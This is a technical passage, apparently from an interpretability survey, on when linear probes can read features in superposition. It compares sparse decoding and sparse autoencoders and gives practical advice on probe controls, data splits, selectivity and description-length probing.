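Two random directions in $d$ dimensions typically overlap by about $1/\sqrt{d}$, or 0.01 in 10,000 dimensions. If 100 other features are active at strength 1 and their overlaps with the probe all have the same sign, the interference is about 1, as large as the signal. If the signs are random, most of the interference cancels and about 0.1 remains. With $k$ other active features, the worst-case interference therefore grows like $k/\sqrt{d}$, and keeping it small takes a width of order $k^2$. The typical interference grows like $\sqrt{k/d}$, so a width of order $k$ is enough.

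### Sparse decoding

A nonlinear decoder can use the fact that few features are active. Take three features in a plane with directions $a_1 = (1, 0)$, $a_2 = (0, 1)$ and $a_3 = (0.6, 0.8)$, and suppose the code is $(0.6, 0.8)$. Features 1 and 2 could produce this code with activations of 0.6 and 0.8, or feature 3 could produce it alone with an activation of 1. Basis pursuit, a standard method of sparse decoding, picks the activations whose absolute values have the smallest sum. The sums are 1.4 for the first combination and 1 for the second, so it picks feature 3 alone.

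Compressed sensing is the theory of when this works. Its central result, published by Candès, Romberg, Tao and Donoho in 2006, is that some matrix $A$ with $d$ of order $k \log(m/k)$ lets basis pursuit recover every $k$-sparse $z$ exactly. Suitable random matrices have this property with high probability. Recovery works because $A$ changes the length of any $2k$-sparse vector only slightly, a condition called the restricted isometry property. If two different $k$-sparse lists had the same code, their difference would be a nonzero $2k$-sparse vector that $A$ maps to zero, which the condition rules out. The three directions at 120 degrees violate this condition.

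A concept can be present in a much narrower layer than basis pursuit needs. With 100 active features, 200 dimensions are enough in principle, because any 200 random directions in 200 dimensions are linearly independent, so no two 100-sparse lists share a code. But with a million possible features, finding the right list by trial would mean searching about $10^{442}$ sets of 100 features, and the slightest noise could change the answer.

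FISTA (the fast iterative shrinkage-thresholding algorithm) is a practical way to do sparse decoding. It looks for the $z$ that minimises

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\lVert h - Az \rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_i |z_i|$$

The first term penalises a poor reconstruction of the code and the second penalises large or numerous feature values. The algorithm needs the directions in $A$, and works as follows:

1. Start with an estimate of zero for every feature.
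2. Subtract the code that the current estimates imply from the actual code. The difference is the residual.
3. Compute the overlap of each feature's direction with the residual, multiply it by a step size $\eta$, and add the result to that feature's estimate. The step size is at most 1 divided by the largest eigenvalue of $A^\top A$.
4. Move every estimate towards zero by $\eta\lambda$, and set it to zero if it is smaller than that.
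5. Extrapolate a little in the direction of the latest change, which speeds up convergence, and go back to step 2. Typical runs take 100 to 300 rounds.

In the plane example, take $\eta = 0.5$ and $\lambda = 0.1$. The three directions overlap with the code by 0.6, 0.8 and 1, so thresholding these linear readings at one half would mark all three features as active. The first round halves the overlaps and subtracts 0.05, which gives 0.25, 0.35 and 0.45. This leaves a residual of $(0.08, 0.09)$, and the second round gives 0.24, 0.345 and 0.46. Feature 3 keeps rising while the other two fall. Within 50 rounds, even without step 5, features 1 and 2 are at exactly zero and feature 3 is at about 0.9. The penalty keeps feature 3 about 0.1 below its true value of 1, and a smaller $\lambda$ reduces this gap.

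A linear probe reads each feature separately, while FISTA estimates them together. When one feature explains part of the code, FISTA subtracts that part from the residual, so that part no longer counts as evidence for the other features.

### What linear reading needs in the worst case

Garg and colleagues ask how wide a layer must be for all $m$ features to be linearly accessible, within a tolerance $\epsilon$, on every $k$-sparse input with values between -1 and 1. They prove that a width of order $k^2 \log m$ is sufficient and that a width of order $(k^2/\log k)\log(m/k)$ is necessary. Both results allow the number of features to grow exponentially with the width. The width needed for linear reading grows nearly quadratically with the number of active features, which is faster than sparse decoding requires.

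The proof that $k^2 \log m$ suffices uses random directions. Each entry of $A$ is chosen at random from $\pm 1/\sqrt{d}$, so every direction has length 1, and each direction serves as its own probe vector. The overlap of two directions is an average of $d$ independent random signs, and Hoeffding's inequality bounds the chance that it exceeds $\mu$ in size by $2e^{-d\mu^2/2}$. There are fewer than $m^2/2$ pairs, so with $d$ a little above $4\ln m/\mu^2$ there is a positive chance that no pair exceeds $\mu$. Setting $\mu = \epsilon/k$ keeps the total interference from $k$ active features to at most $\epsilon$.

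The lower bound must hold for every choice of directions and probe vectors, including choices where directions nearly coincide. Suppose a layer is too narrow for linear probes to read a million features within a tolerance of 0.5 when 10 are active at once.

- The matrix $B^\top A$ has rank at most $d$, and its diagonal entries are within 0.5 of 1. By a theorem of Noga Alon, a matrix with ones on the diagonal and very small entries elsewhere must have high rank. Every group of about 24,390 features (that is, $m/(4k+1)$) must therefore contain a pair in which one feature's probe picks up more than $\epsilon/k = 0.05$ of the other.
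- If every group of that size contains such a pair, the pairs must be numerous. Turán's theorem, a result about graphs, gives the count, and it follows that some probe picks up more than 0.05 from each of at least 20 other features.
- At least 10 of those 20 overlaps have the same sign. On an input where just those 10 features are on, the probe's output is off by more than $10 \times 0.05 = 0.5$, which breaks the tolerance.

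A probe for an on-off feature only has to land on the right side of a threshold, not estimate a value. Garg and colleagues show that the layer still needs a width of the same order. If we scale each probe vector so that $b_i \cdot a_i = 1$, its threshold must be below 1, because the probe has to fire when only its own feature is on. Then $k$ other features that each contribute more than $1/k$ are enough to make it fire when its own feature is off. They state this result for $k < \sqrt{m}$, but the step that uses Alon's theorem requires roughly $4k^3 < m$, so the proof as written covers fewer cases.

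Adding a constant and an increasing activation function to the probe doesn't help either. Such a function never reverses the order of two scores, so if $\sigma(w \cdot h + b)$ separates "on" from "off", a threshold on $w \cdot h$ does too. A single ReLU unit in the next layer therefore has the same limit as a linear probe. Garg and colleagues leave open how much a two-layer network, such as an MLP probe, would gain.

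### A million features, 100 active

Barin-Pacela, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Probing, Start Coding*, put numbers into these formulas for a million features with 100 active, setting the unknown constants to one. Sparse decoding then needs

$$100 \times \ln(10{,}000) \approx 920$$

dimensions, and linear reading needs

$$\frac{100^2}{\ln 100} \times \ln(10{,}000) = 20{,}000$$

They point out that 4,096, a typical width for a language model's layers, lies well above the first number and far below the second.

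The comparison shows how the formulas scale, but 20,000 is not a proven requirement. Garg and colleagues' lower bound applies only if the tolerance is above $\sqrt{5}\,k^{3/2}/\sqrt{m}$, which is 2.24 here. A probe that always outputs zero is never off by more than 1, so it already meets every tolerance the theorem covers at these numbers. With 10 active features, the tolerance only has to be above 0.07, which is reasonable.

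A cruder version of the argument has no unknown constants. An $n \times n$ matrix with ones on the diagonal and other entries no larger than $\mu$ has rank at least $n/(1 + (n-1)\mu^2)$. For 100 active features and a tolerance of 0.5, each group has about 2,494 features. The off-diagonal entries are at most 0.005, or 0.01 after scaling the diagonal up to 1, so the layer needs at least about 2,000 dimensions. The random construction, with its own constants, gives an upper bound of 2.2 million dimensions, which is useless because a million would already give every feature its own dimension. These arguments therefore show only that the required width is between about 2,000 and a million dimensions.

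The figure for sparse decoding is also slightly too low. In simulations with 50 to 200 features, Barin-Pacela and colleagues found that recovery with known directions became nearly perfect at about $2k\ln(m/k)$ dimensions. For the million features, that would be roughly 1,840 dimensions.

### What linear reading needs on most inputs

The quadratic cost comes from the demand that the probes work on every combination of active features, however unlikely. Vompa (2026), in *High-Probability Guarantees for Linear Accessibility in Feature Superposition*, drops that demand. Fix a set of $k$ active features, draw all the directions at random, and use each direction as its own probe vector. The interference in one reading is then a sum of terms with random signs, and the chance that it exceeds $\epsilon$ is at most $2e^{-d\epsilon^2/2k}$. Adding up this chance over all $m$ features shows that, without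 noise, every reading is within $\epsilon$ with probability at least $1 - \delta$ if

$$d \ge \frac{2k}{\epsilon^2}\ln\frac{2m}{\delta}$$

The required width now grows in proportion to $k$, the number of active features. For a million features, a tolerance of 0.5 and a failure rate of 1%, the formula gives about 15,300 dimensions with 100 active features and 1,530 with 10. A layer of 4,096 dimensions is wide enough for up to 26 active features.

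The better scaling therefore makes little difference at $k = 100$, where it gives 15,300 instead of the worst-case formula's 20,000. The constants and $k$ matter as much as the exponent, and nobody knows $k$ for a real language model.

| Requirement, for a million features | 100 active | 10 active |
|---|---|---|
| Sparse decoding, every input, constant set to 1 | 920 | 115 |
| Linear, every input, necessary order, constant set to 1 | 20,000 | 500 |
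| Linear, every input, sufficient order, constant set to 1 | 138,000 | 1,380 |
| All linear readings within 0.5, 99% of the time | 15,300 | 1,530 |
| One linear reading within 0.5, 99% of the time | 4,240 | 424 |

Only the last two rows use real constants. The 1,380 in the third row becomes about 22,000 with its real constant and a tolerance of 0.5.

Vompa's bound is fairly tight. In simulations with 512 to 4,096 features and up to 24 active, a slightly sharper estimate based on the normal distribution came close to the observed failure rate as failures became rare. For the million features with 100 active, that estimate gives about 13,100 dimensions, compared with 15,300 from the bound.

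The guarantee holds for any set of active features chosen before the directions are drawn, so in an average random layer at most 1% of inputs fail. Someone who knows the directions can still find inputs that fail badly. In 15,300 dimensions, the 100 features that overlap most with a given probe have an average overlap of about 0.032. Turning them all on produces an interference of 3.2, more than six times the tolerance. Random directions would need about 630,000 dimensions to keep that input within the tolerance.

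### What one probe needs

Someone testing a layer for one concept needs only one correct reading per input, not a million at once. The last row of the table applies the same tail bound to a single probe, and the normal approximation is even more favourable. If 100 features out of a million are on at strength 1, in random directions in 4,096 dimensions, the interference has a standard deviation of $\sqrt{100/4096} \approx 0.156$. A threshold at one half then misclassifies about 0.07% of inputs.

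That is still too many false alarms for a very rare concept. Each feature is on in 1 of 10,000 inputs, so a million inputs contain 100 true cases, and the probe adds almost 700 false alarms. Raising the threshold to 0.75 cuts the false alarms to about one but misses 5% of the true cases. A layer with 4,000 dimensions, a fifth of the supposedly necessary 20,000, can therefore support a very good linear probe.

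Under these assumptions the AUC of the probe is approximately

$$\text{AUC} \approx \Phi\!\left(\sqrt{\frac{d}{2k}}\right)$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. It is 0.99 with ten dimensions per active feature, 0.84 with two and 0.76 with one. It comes close to 0.5 only when the active features far outnumber the dimensions. By then sparse decoding has failed too, since it needs about $2\ln(m/k)$ dimensions per active feature. At that width the formula gives an AUC of 0.94 if a tenth of all features are active and 0.999 if one in 10,000 is.

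So superposition along random directions can't by itself explain why a linear probe scores at chance on a code from which a decoder recovers the concept. A result like that points to a different format, such as the magnitude or XOR codes described earlier, or to a feature that is weak compared with the others. If a feature has a tenth of the others' strength, the square root in the formula is multiplied by 0.1, and the 0.999 drops to 0.62. A sparse decoder could still recover the feature exactly if there were no noise. The directions in trained networks aren't random, and the active features in a sentence aren't independent, so the formula is a guide to what is plausible, not a bound.

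The choice of score matters even more here than it did for two features. Shi and colleagues show that if the features are uncorrelated and have equal variance, the average $R^2$ of the best linear readings is at most $d/m$, again because $B^\top A$ has rank at most $d$ and so can reproduce variation in only $d$ of the $m$ directions of feature space. For two opposite features in one dimension, this limit is 1/2, as before. For a million features in 4,096 dimensions, it is 0.004, although the probe described above has an AUC above 0.9999. A regression on a rare feature is fitted almost entirely to inputs where the feature is off, and there even slight interference is large compared with the feature's tiny variance.

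### Unseen combinations of features

A probe learns from the combinations of features in its training data, and interference can behave differently on new combinations. Prieto and colleagues note that constructive interference between related words becomes less reliable when test examples have different correlations from the training data. Vompa gives the example of "Christmas in July", where "Christmas" appears with "July" instead of the usual "December".

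Barin-Pacela and colleagues tested this with simulated codes. Each input had 10 active features, with strengths drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. The features lay along random directions in a space with fewer dimensions than features. The label was whether feature 1's strength exceeded one half. In the training data, when feature 1 was active, the other nine active features came from the first half of the feature list. When it was inactive, the 10 active features could be any of the others. In the test data, feature 1 was always active and the other nine always came from the second half.

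With up to 500 features, the linear probe labelled 83% of these new combinations correctly. Learned sparse coding, which estimates the feature directions from unlabelled activations and then decodes each input with FISTA, reached 92%. FISTA with the true directions reached about 97% and stayed near that level up to 10,000 features. The code therefore contained the information across this range, and a good enough nonlinear decoder could use it on combinations absent from the training data.

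The linear probe's errors have two likely causes. One is ordinary interference, which would occur even if the combinations had not changed. The other is how the training data was split. In training, an active feature from the second half was a sign that feature 1 was inactive, so a probe with a noisy reading of feature 1 could lower its loss by giving those features negative weight. In the test, nine of them were active every time, which lowered the score.

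A rough calculation separates the error caused by the narrow layer from the error caused by the training split. In one experiment, with 100 features in 47 dimensions, the linear probe scored 68% on the new combinations of features and learned sparse coding scored 88%. The interference from the nine other features active alongside feature 1 has a standard deviation of about 0.25. A probe that used feature 1's own direction and a well-placed threshold should therefore score about 80%, whichever other features were active. Of the trained probe's 32 points of error, about 20 would then come from the narrow layer and 12 from the training split.

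The AUC supports this interpretation. For the linear probe of feature 1, it stayed around 0.93 on new combinations as the number of features grew. The probe still ranked most examples correctly, so some of its errors probably came from a threshold that no longer suited the test data. No linear probe in the experiment fell close to chance.

Learned sparse coding stopped finding the right directions as the number of features grew. At 10,000 features, its estimates had a correlation of only about 0.3 with the true feature values, and its accuracy fell below the linear probe's. The linear probe has labels for the concept and needs to find only one direction, while sparse coding has to find them all without labels.

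### Why sparse autoencoders did not help

A sparse autoencoder is a network with one wide hidden layer that learns to reconstruct activations as a weighted sum of a few learned directions. It is the most common tool for finding features in language models, and it would be a natural replacement for sparse decoding because it is much faster. Its encoder estimates all the feature values in one pass, typically by applying a ReLU to weighted sums of the activations. Each estimate is an increasing function of a linear reading, so Garg and colleagues' limit also applies to sparse autoencoders, as Vompa points out.

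In the simulations, predictions from sparse autoencoders were no better than those from the raw activations. To find out why, Barin-Pacela and colleagues kept the directions that each autoencoder had learned and replaced its encoder with FISTA. With 10 active features, the correlation with the true feature values stayed between about 0.15 and 0.4, compared with 0.75 to 0.95 for sparse coding that had learned its own directions. The autoencoders had learned the wrong directions, and a better encoder couldn't compensate for that. A Top-K autoencoder, which keeps only the $k$ largest values, found good directions for 100 features but not for 5,000. On the larger problem, it activated about 10 features per input, which was the correct number, but only 3% of them were the right ones.

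In their abstract in the conference proceedings, Barin-Pacela and colleagues instead blame the one-pass encoder and report that FISTA substantially improves results even with an autoencoder's directions. They also mention in an appendix to the full text that replacing the encoder with FISTA closes part of the gap. The full text's main experiments suggest that the directions are the larger problem, but the encoder probably contributes.

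Vompa tested iterative encoders on real models, with the number of active features fixed at 32. For CLIP, an image model, letting the encoder correct its estimates over 16 rounds raised the $R^2$ of the reconstruction from 0.70 to 0.76. For the language model Qwen3-4B, the same correction did not raise the $R^2$, which was already 0.999. But matching pursuit, which repeatedly picks the best-matching direction and subtracts its contribution, preserved the model's predictions better than a one-pass encoder. Replacing the original activations with its reconstructions raised the prediction loss by 0.04, compared with 0.10 for the one-pass encoder. So one-pass encoders miss something in real activations, though the experiment does not show which concepts.

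### Small differences in language models

The same ranking of methods appears in real language models, but the differences are tiny. Barin-Pacela and colleagues trained logistic probes on eight text-classification datasets, using either the raw activations or each method's feature values as input. The table gives the average accuracy in percent.

| Model and layer | Linear probe on raw activations | Sparse autoencoder | Learned sparse coding |
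|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70M, layer 4 | 92.21 | 92.21 | 92.38 |
| Gemma-2-2B, layer 12 | 95.62 | 94.63 | 95.79 |

Learned sparse coding beat the linear probe by 0.17 points on both models. On Pythia-70M, that margin is about the size of the variation between the three training runs. On Gemma-2-2B, sparse coding did better on six of the eight datasets. The results also fit *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni et al., 2025), which found no way of combining sparse autoencoders with simple probes that consistently beat simple probes alone.

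All eight datasets test familiar combinations of concepts, because no public benchmark withholds known combinations in natural text. The simulations' main finding, the advantage on new combinations, is therefore untested in language models. The datasets also cover broad concepts, such as a text's topic, language or sentiment, which are probably strong features in the activations and so the easiest for a linear probe to read.

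Lu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Concept Search*, offer indirect evidence about new combinations. They estimated one or a few directions for each concept from examples of that concept alone, then used the angles between them to predict which combinations a language model would get wrong. Models made more errors when the directions were closer together, both on questions that chain two facts and when recalling facts in different languages. Lu, Zhang and colleagues suggest that the models decode imperfectly, since compressed sensing guarantees exact recovery only without noise. But they tested the models' answers rather than probes, and close directions alone do not prevent linear reading, as the example with $(1, 0)$ and $(1, 1)$ shows.

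A probe can also fail on new combinations when the layer has enough dimensions. According to *Beyond Decodability*, image models trained from scratch often have features that a linear probe reads well on familiar combinations, but the models' activations are not sums of one part per feature, and the models fail to generalise to new combinations. The additive structure appeared only with very diverse training data. If $h = Az$ does not hold, neither the width bounds nor FISTA applies, so a linear probe's failure on new combinations does not by itself show that the layer is too narrow.

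## Running the test on a compressed layer

A linear probe can score low on a code because the format has changed, too many features share the layer, the information is gone, or the probe was fitted badly. Telling these causes apart requires scores from several kinds of probe at several places in the network, all on the same examples. Many tests go wrong before the probe is fitted, through errors in the labels or in how the data is split.

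### Labels and splits

The test starts with a written rule for labeling the examples. The rule "the sentence names a country" doesn't settle whether "Peruvian" counts, and such ambiguity can lead to wrong labels. If a random 5% of the labels are wrong, even a perfect probe scores only about 95%. The concept should also be as independent as possible of other properties the code may contain, because a linear probe can detect a correlated property instead.

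Near-duplicates have to stay on the same side of the train-test split. Sentences from one template, answers to one question and words from one text often have very similar activations. If some are in the training data and others in the test data, the probe can match test examples to similar training examples instead of detecting the concept. *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures* (2026) reports one effect, measured with a probe on a 4-billion-parameter model, that was 0.085 when reasoning traces for the same problem could fall on both sides of the split and 0.037 when they could not.

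*Linear Separability of Activation Representations after Supervised Fine-Tuning on Incorrect Responses* (2026) traced inflated probe scores to short or formulaic responses whose averaged activations were identical or nearly so. Giving each cluster of near-duplicates a group number and keeping each group entirely in the training set or the test set addresses this leakage. *When and Why Do Linear Bias Probes Fail?* (2026) suggests scoring the probe under both a random and a grouped split, because the difference between the two scores measures leakage with little extra work.

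Leakage can also push a score below chance. *Decomposition-Induced Context-Memory Conflict* (2026) used a dataset that stores two versions of each example, with opposite labels. A random split often put one version in the training data and the other in the test data, and accuracy at layer 8 was 24%. Keeping both versions on the same side of the split gave 56% at that layer and about 88% at the best layer. The same paper describes a formatting bug that added the start-of-text marker twice. With the bug, a probe on the language model Mistral-7B had an AUC of 0.53, and fixing it changed both the AUC and the choice of layer. A chance score can come from a bug like this instead of the bottleneck, so it helps to check first that the network's ordinary outputs look right on the test inputs.

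### Where to probe

The test applies a linear probe to three sets of activations: the layer before the bottleneck, the code, and the reconstruction. The training and test examples must be the same for all three. If the network has no decoder that estimates the earlier activations, the next layer can replace the reconstruction, provided the code is its only input. Researchers should record whether they took the activations before or after each nonlinearity, since a single ReLU can change the result.

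As an extra test, the probe fitted on the original activations can be applied to the reconstruction without retraining. If it still works, the decoder has restored the concept in its original format. If only a newly fitted probe works, the decoder has restored the concept in a somewhat different format. For example, the old probe might give +1 for positive examples and -1 for negative ones on the original activations, but 0.3 and 0.1 on the reconstruction. Its threshold at zero would then label every example positive, but its AUC would still be 1, so the decoder has kept the direction but lost the scale.

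If there is enough compute, training the bottleneck several times from different random starting weights also helps. The resulting encoders may differ in whether they store a concept linearly, so a probe result applies only to the encoder tested.

### Fitting the linear probe

A good recent model for this step comes from Mehrafarin and Konstas (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers*. They saved a language model's activation vector at every word-piece of its step-by-step reasoning. They then pasted each vector into a second run, in which the model had to answer the same question without showing any steps. The label says whether the second run gave the right answer. For Llama 3.1 8B this produced 1.77 million vectors per layer from 9,120 questions. Vectors from one chain of reasoning are strongly correlated, so the number of questions is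 the better guide to the sample size. For each of 25 tasks, they proceeded as follows:

1. Sort the questions, not the vectors, into five groups, called folds. To score one fold, train a probe on the remaining four.
2. Subtract each coordinate's mean and divide by its standard deviation, using the probe's training data only.
3. Try penalties from $10^{-4}$ to $10^{3}$ within the four training folds, training on three and scoring the fourth, and refit on all four with the best value.
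4. Run the optimiser until the gradient is practically zero.
5. Balance the two classes for training, but compute the AUC on the natural mix.

The AUC averaged 0.84 over the tasks, and within a task it typically varied between folds by about 0.01.

Steps 2 and 3 guard against the case described earlier, in which a penalty made a perfectly readable code look empty. Standardising treats each coordinate separately, so it doesn't help if the concept lies along a low-variance combination of several coordinates. The sweep therefore has to include very weak penalties, and its range should be extended if the best value is at the end.

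Reports usually give an interval over random seeds. A logistic probe has one best solution whatever the seed, so the seeds should change the split or the encoder. Even then the interval leaves out part of the uncertainty that comes from a finite test set. For a probe with no information and independent test examples, $n_+$ positive and $n_-$ negative, the standard error of the AUC is

$$\sqrt{\frac{n_+ + n_- + 1}{12\,n_+ n_-}}$$

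The standard error of a chance-level AUC is 0.058 with 50 examples of each class, so an AUC of 0.60 is not clearly different from chance. With 500 of each, it is 0.018. The true uncertainty is larger when examples are related, such as several answers to the same question. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) accounts for this with a bootstrap, which recomputes the score on random resamples of the test set, and it resamples whole questions instead of single answers.

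### A ladder of nonlinear probes

If the linear probe fails on the code, the next probe should be only slightly stronger, because the weakest probe that succeeds is evidence about the format. One easy step is to fit the linear probe separately within subgroups, which requires no new kind of probe. In the four-point code, food sentences are coded as 1 if they mention a country and 3 if they don't, so a threshold at 2 separates them. A threshold at -2 does the same for the other sentences. This method exposes magnitude and XOR codes, but only if the tester can guess which second property is involved.

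A quadratic probe doesn't need that guess, but its squares and products add 2,080 inputs for a 64-dimensional code and 295,296 for a 768-dimensional one. The larger probe needs a strong regularization penalty or a lot of data. Reducing the code with PCA first would lower the number of inputs, but it may discard a concept that accounts for little variance.

A quadratic probe can be weaker than a linear one. *On the Dynamics & Transferability of Latent Generalization during Memorization* (Ketha and Ramaswamy, 2026) tests a quadratic probe on image networks trained on partly random labels. The probe finds the main directions of each class's activations, measured from the origin, and assigns a new example to the class whose directions make the smallest angle with it. It did better than a linear probe on the best layers of ResNet-18 and worse in other cases. It would fail completely on the four-point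 code, even for food, because every class lies along the same line and all the angles are zero. Each probe on the ladder should therefore include the previous one as a special case.

Spiridonov and colleagues built their decoders this way. Their target was the layer's own input instead of a label, but the design carries over to classification:

$$\text{score}(h) = w \cdot h + b + w_2 \cdot \sigma(W_1 h + b_1)$$

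Here $\sigma$ is a smooth nonlinear function. They first solved the linear part in closed form. They then set the nonlinear part's output weights to zero, so that training started from the linear solution, and stopped training early to limit overfitting. An MLP fitted this way should rarely do much worse than the linear probe. They used hidden layers 1, 4 and 16 times as wide as the code.

Testing a layer with wider and wider decoders is useful only if the scores eventually level off. Spiridonov and colleagues set two conditions in advance for 60 combinations of layer and encoder. Increasing the decoder's width from 4× to 16× should change $R^2$ by less than 0.01 in at least 80% of them, and a decoder trained on shuffled targets should have a held-out $R^2$ below 0.1 in at least 90%. Only 63% of the combinations met the first condition, and 58% met the second. The scores levelled off in every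 case where the layer did not really compress its input, but in only 44% of the 39 cases where it did. So when a layer does compress its input, even the widest decoder may give only a lower bound on what the code contains.

However, the shuffled-target scores averaged 0.107 and 0.124 for the two wider decoders, which is odd because shuffling leaves nothing to learn that would carry over to new inputs. The way $R^2$ was computed may explain part of this. If it pools the variance of coordinates with different means, then predicting each coordinate's mean already scores above zero.

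Changing the decoder affected the encoders' scores more than their ranking. In 18 of 20 layers, whichever encoder (trained or random) scored higher with the linear decoder also scored higher with the widest one.

The last probe to try is the network's own decoder followed by a linear probe. The decoder may have millions of weights, but if they stay frozen, only the linear probe is fitted to the labels. Choi and colleagues instead trained the rest of the network together with the probe, which gave it far more room to learn the task. A frozen decoder has also learned from the network's whole training set, which is usually much larger than the set of labelled examples, so it can succeed where a new MLP fails. If the suspected problem is crowding by many sparse features, sparse decoding is also worth trying.

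### Shuffled labels and reference networks

A nonlinear probe that succeeds has to pass some controls. One is to shuffle the labels and repeat the whole procedure, including the choice of penalty. *From Behavior to Mechanism* (2026) did this 200 times per layer because its probe had 8,192 inputs and only 100 examples, so it could fit the training data perfectly even if the layer contained no information about the labels. If $b$ of $m$ shuffled runs do at least as well as the real one, the p-value is $(b+1)/(m+1)$. With 200 shuffles it can't go below 1/201, or about 0.005, which is too coarse for a tester who scans 20 layers, because the usual correction for 20 tests requires 0.0025.

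Probing a network with random weights shows how much of a score comes from the input and the architecture. Ketha and Ramaswamy's quadratic probe scored well above chance on untrained networks. If an MLP recovers a concept as well from a random encoder's code as from the trained encoder's, training probably did nothing special for that concept. The information still survived the bottleneck, so this control tests what training did, not whether information was lost. A random encoder also doesn't set a lower bound on what a trained one keeps, since Spiridonov and colleagues found that in 10 of 13 image networks, trained layers kept, on average, slightly less of their input than random ones.

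Sometimes a network retrained from scratch without the information in question is available as a stricter reference. In *Do Vision Models Truly Forget?*, Yu, Zeng and colleagues (2026) tested methods meant to make a network forget one class of images. A network that has never seen a class may still separate it from the others, so a high probe score alone is weak evidence that the network remembers it. Yu, Zeng and colleagues therefore compared each score with that of a network retrained without the class, and found differences of up to 15.4 percentage points. They used the same penalty for every network, which could skew the comparison if the activations differ in scale and have not been standardised.

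### Control tasks and selectivity

Shuffled labels have no pattern, so they can't show whether a probe is memorising which label goes with which word. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, introduced a control for this. Each distinct word gets one random label, which it keeps wherever it appears. If the word "dog" draws the label "verb", then every "dog" in the training and test data is a verb. A probe can learn this task only by identifying the word and remembering its label. Selectivity is the difference between the two accuracies:

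$$\text{selectivity} = \text{accuracy on the real task} - \text{accuracy on the control task}$$

Accuracy on the control task has a ceiling. If 95% of the test words appeared in training and the probe guesses 10% of the others correctly, the best possible accuracy is 95.5%.

Hewitt and Liang probed ELMo, a language model from 2018, for 45 parts of speech:

| Probe | Real task | Control task | Selectivity |
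|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| MLP, 1,000 hidden units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| MLP, 10 hidden units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

The large MLP gained 0.1 points on the real task and more than 21 on the random one, so its small advantage may come from memorization. Cutting the hidden layer to 10 units removed much of its capacity to memorize, with almost no loss of accuracy on the real task. Dropout, which switches off random units during training, did not reliably help, although it was then the most common way to restrain a probe.

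Controls can also test for other kinds of shortcut. Mehrafarin and Konstas worried that their probe might only detect how far along the chain of reasoning a vector came from, because early vectors led to the right answer more often. In one control, they gave every position in the chain its own random label. In another, they shuffled the real labels among vectors at the same position, which kept each position's success rate the same. On Llama, the real probe had an average AUC of 0.836, against 0.615 and 0.552 for the controls, so position explains only a small part of the score. On one task with Qwen 2.5 7B, the real probe had an AUC of 0.524, slightly worse than the random-position control, so position could explain everything that probe detected.

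Control tasks are still standard, and *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a 2026 survey, presents them as the baseline for probes. It describes them as random labels on inputs, which blurs the difference between control tasks and shuffled labels. To build a control task for a yes-or-no concept such as country, one could flip a coin for each main noun and give every sentence with that noun the same label. All sentences about rivers might then get one label and all sentences about bread the other.

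Selectivity is a poor way to compare a code with the layer before it, because the bottleneck may also make words harder to identify. Suppose a probe scores 97% on the real task and 80% on the control task before the bottleneck, and 85% and 55% on the code. Selectivity rises from 17 to 30 points even though the concept has become harder to read. Hewitt and Liang found a mild case of this in ELMo, whose second layer had lower part-of-speech accuracy than its first (96.6% against 97.2%) but higher selectivity (31.4 against 26.0). A report should give both accuracies as well as the difference.

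*Probing via Prompting* (2022) challenges Hewitt and Liang's assumption that only the probe itself can learn a control task. The paper tested a method that prompts the language model for the label instead of training a classifier on its activations. The method's 74% score on a control task made it look like the least selective method, although the paper's other experiments suggested otherwise. The paper concludes that the network may also contribute to the control score, for example by making words easy to identify. Low selectivity therefore means that memorization could explain a probe's result, but doesn't prove that it does.

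### Learning curves and description length

Memorising usually takes more data than learning a simple rule, so it helps to train each probe on increasing numbers of examples, such as 500, 1,000, 2,000 and 4,000, and plot the scores. If the linear probe stays at 0.5 while the MLP probe climbs and levels off at 0.95, the layer probably stores the information in a nonlinear format. If the MLP probe is still improving at the largest size, its score is only weak evidence of what the layer lacks.

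A shortage of training data can make a computation appear to add information. The 2020 paper *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, by Pimentel and colleagues, compared BERT's vector for a word in context with a fixed vector that depends only on which word it is. In principle the word can be worked out from BERT's vector, so BERT's vector can't be less informative. Yet for Turkish parts of speech, the best probes left 0.36 bits of uncertainty with BERT's vector and 0.23 with the fixed one. The paper attributes such reversals to finite training sets. For the same reason, a probe on a reconstruction can do better than every probe on the code it was computed from. Limited data especially affects nonlinear probes. On datasets of the size typical for bias audits, *When and Why Do Linear Bias Probes Fail?* found that nonlinear probes had a lower median AUC than the linear probe,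 by 0.015 for MLP probes and 0.068 for kernel probes.

Description length turns a learning curve into a single number. Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, imagine that Alice and Bob both have the activations, but only Alice has the labels. She sends them to Bob in as few bits as possible. In the online version, she sends a first block of labels without any compression. Both then train the same probe on that block, and Alice uses its predictions to compress the next one. They retrain on everything sent so far and continue. Suppose there are $K$ classes and $S$ blocks $B_1, \dots, B_S$, the first with $n_1$ labels. If $q_{j-1}$ is the probe trained on all the blocks before $B_j$, the total is

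$$L_{\text{online}} = n_1 \log_2 K + \sum_{j=2}^{S} \; \sum_{m \in B_j} \log_2 \frac{1}{q_{j-1}(y_m \mid x_m)}$$

The sum is just the log loss on each new block before the probe has trained on it. Here is an invented example with 1,000 balanced yes-or-no labels:

| Labels sent | Linear probe, wide layer | MLP probe, code |
|---|---|---|
| 1-100, uncompressed | 100 bits | 100 bits |
| 101-200 | 100 × 0.4 = 40 | 100 × 1.0 = 100 |
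| 201-400 | 200 × 0.2 = 40 | 200 × 0.7 = 140 |
| 401-1,000 | 600 × 0.1 = 60 | 600 × 0.3 = 180 |
| Total | 240 bits | 520 bits |

Suppose that after training on all 1,000 labels, either probe could encode them in 100 bits. The final fit is then the same, but the MLP on the code needed much more data to reach it. Voita and Titov treat the excess over the final fit, 140 bits for the wide layer and 420 for the code, as the number of bits needed to describe the probe. *Does Compression Imply Generalization?* (2026) has since supported this by proving that the excess is an upper bound on a form of description length for the trained weights.

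Their alternative, the variational code, charges for the weights directly:

$$L_{\text{var}} = \text{KL}(\beta \,\|\, \alpha) - \mathbb{E}_{\theta \sim \beta} \sum_i \log_2 p_\theta(y_i \mid x_i)$$

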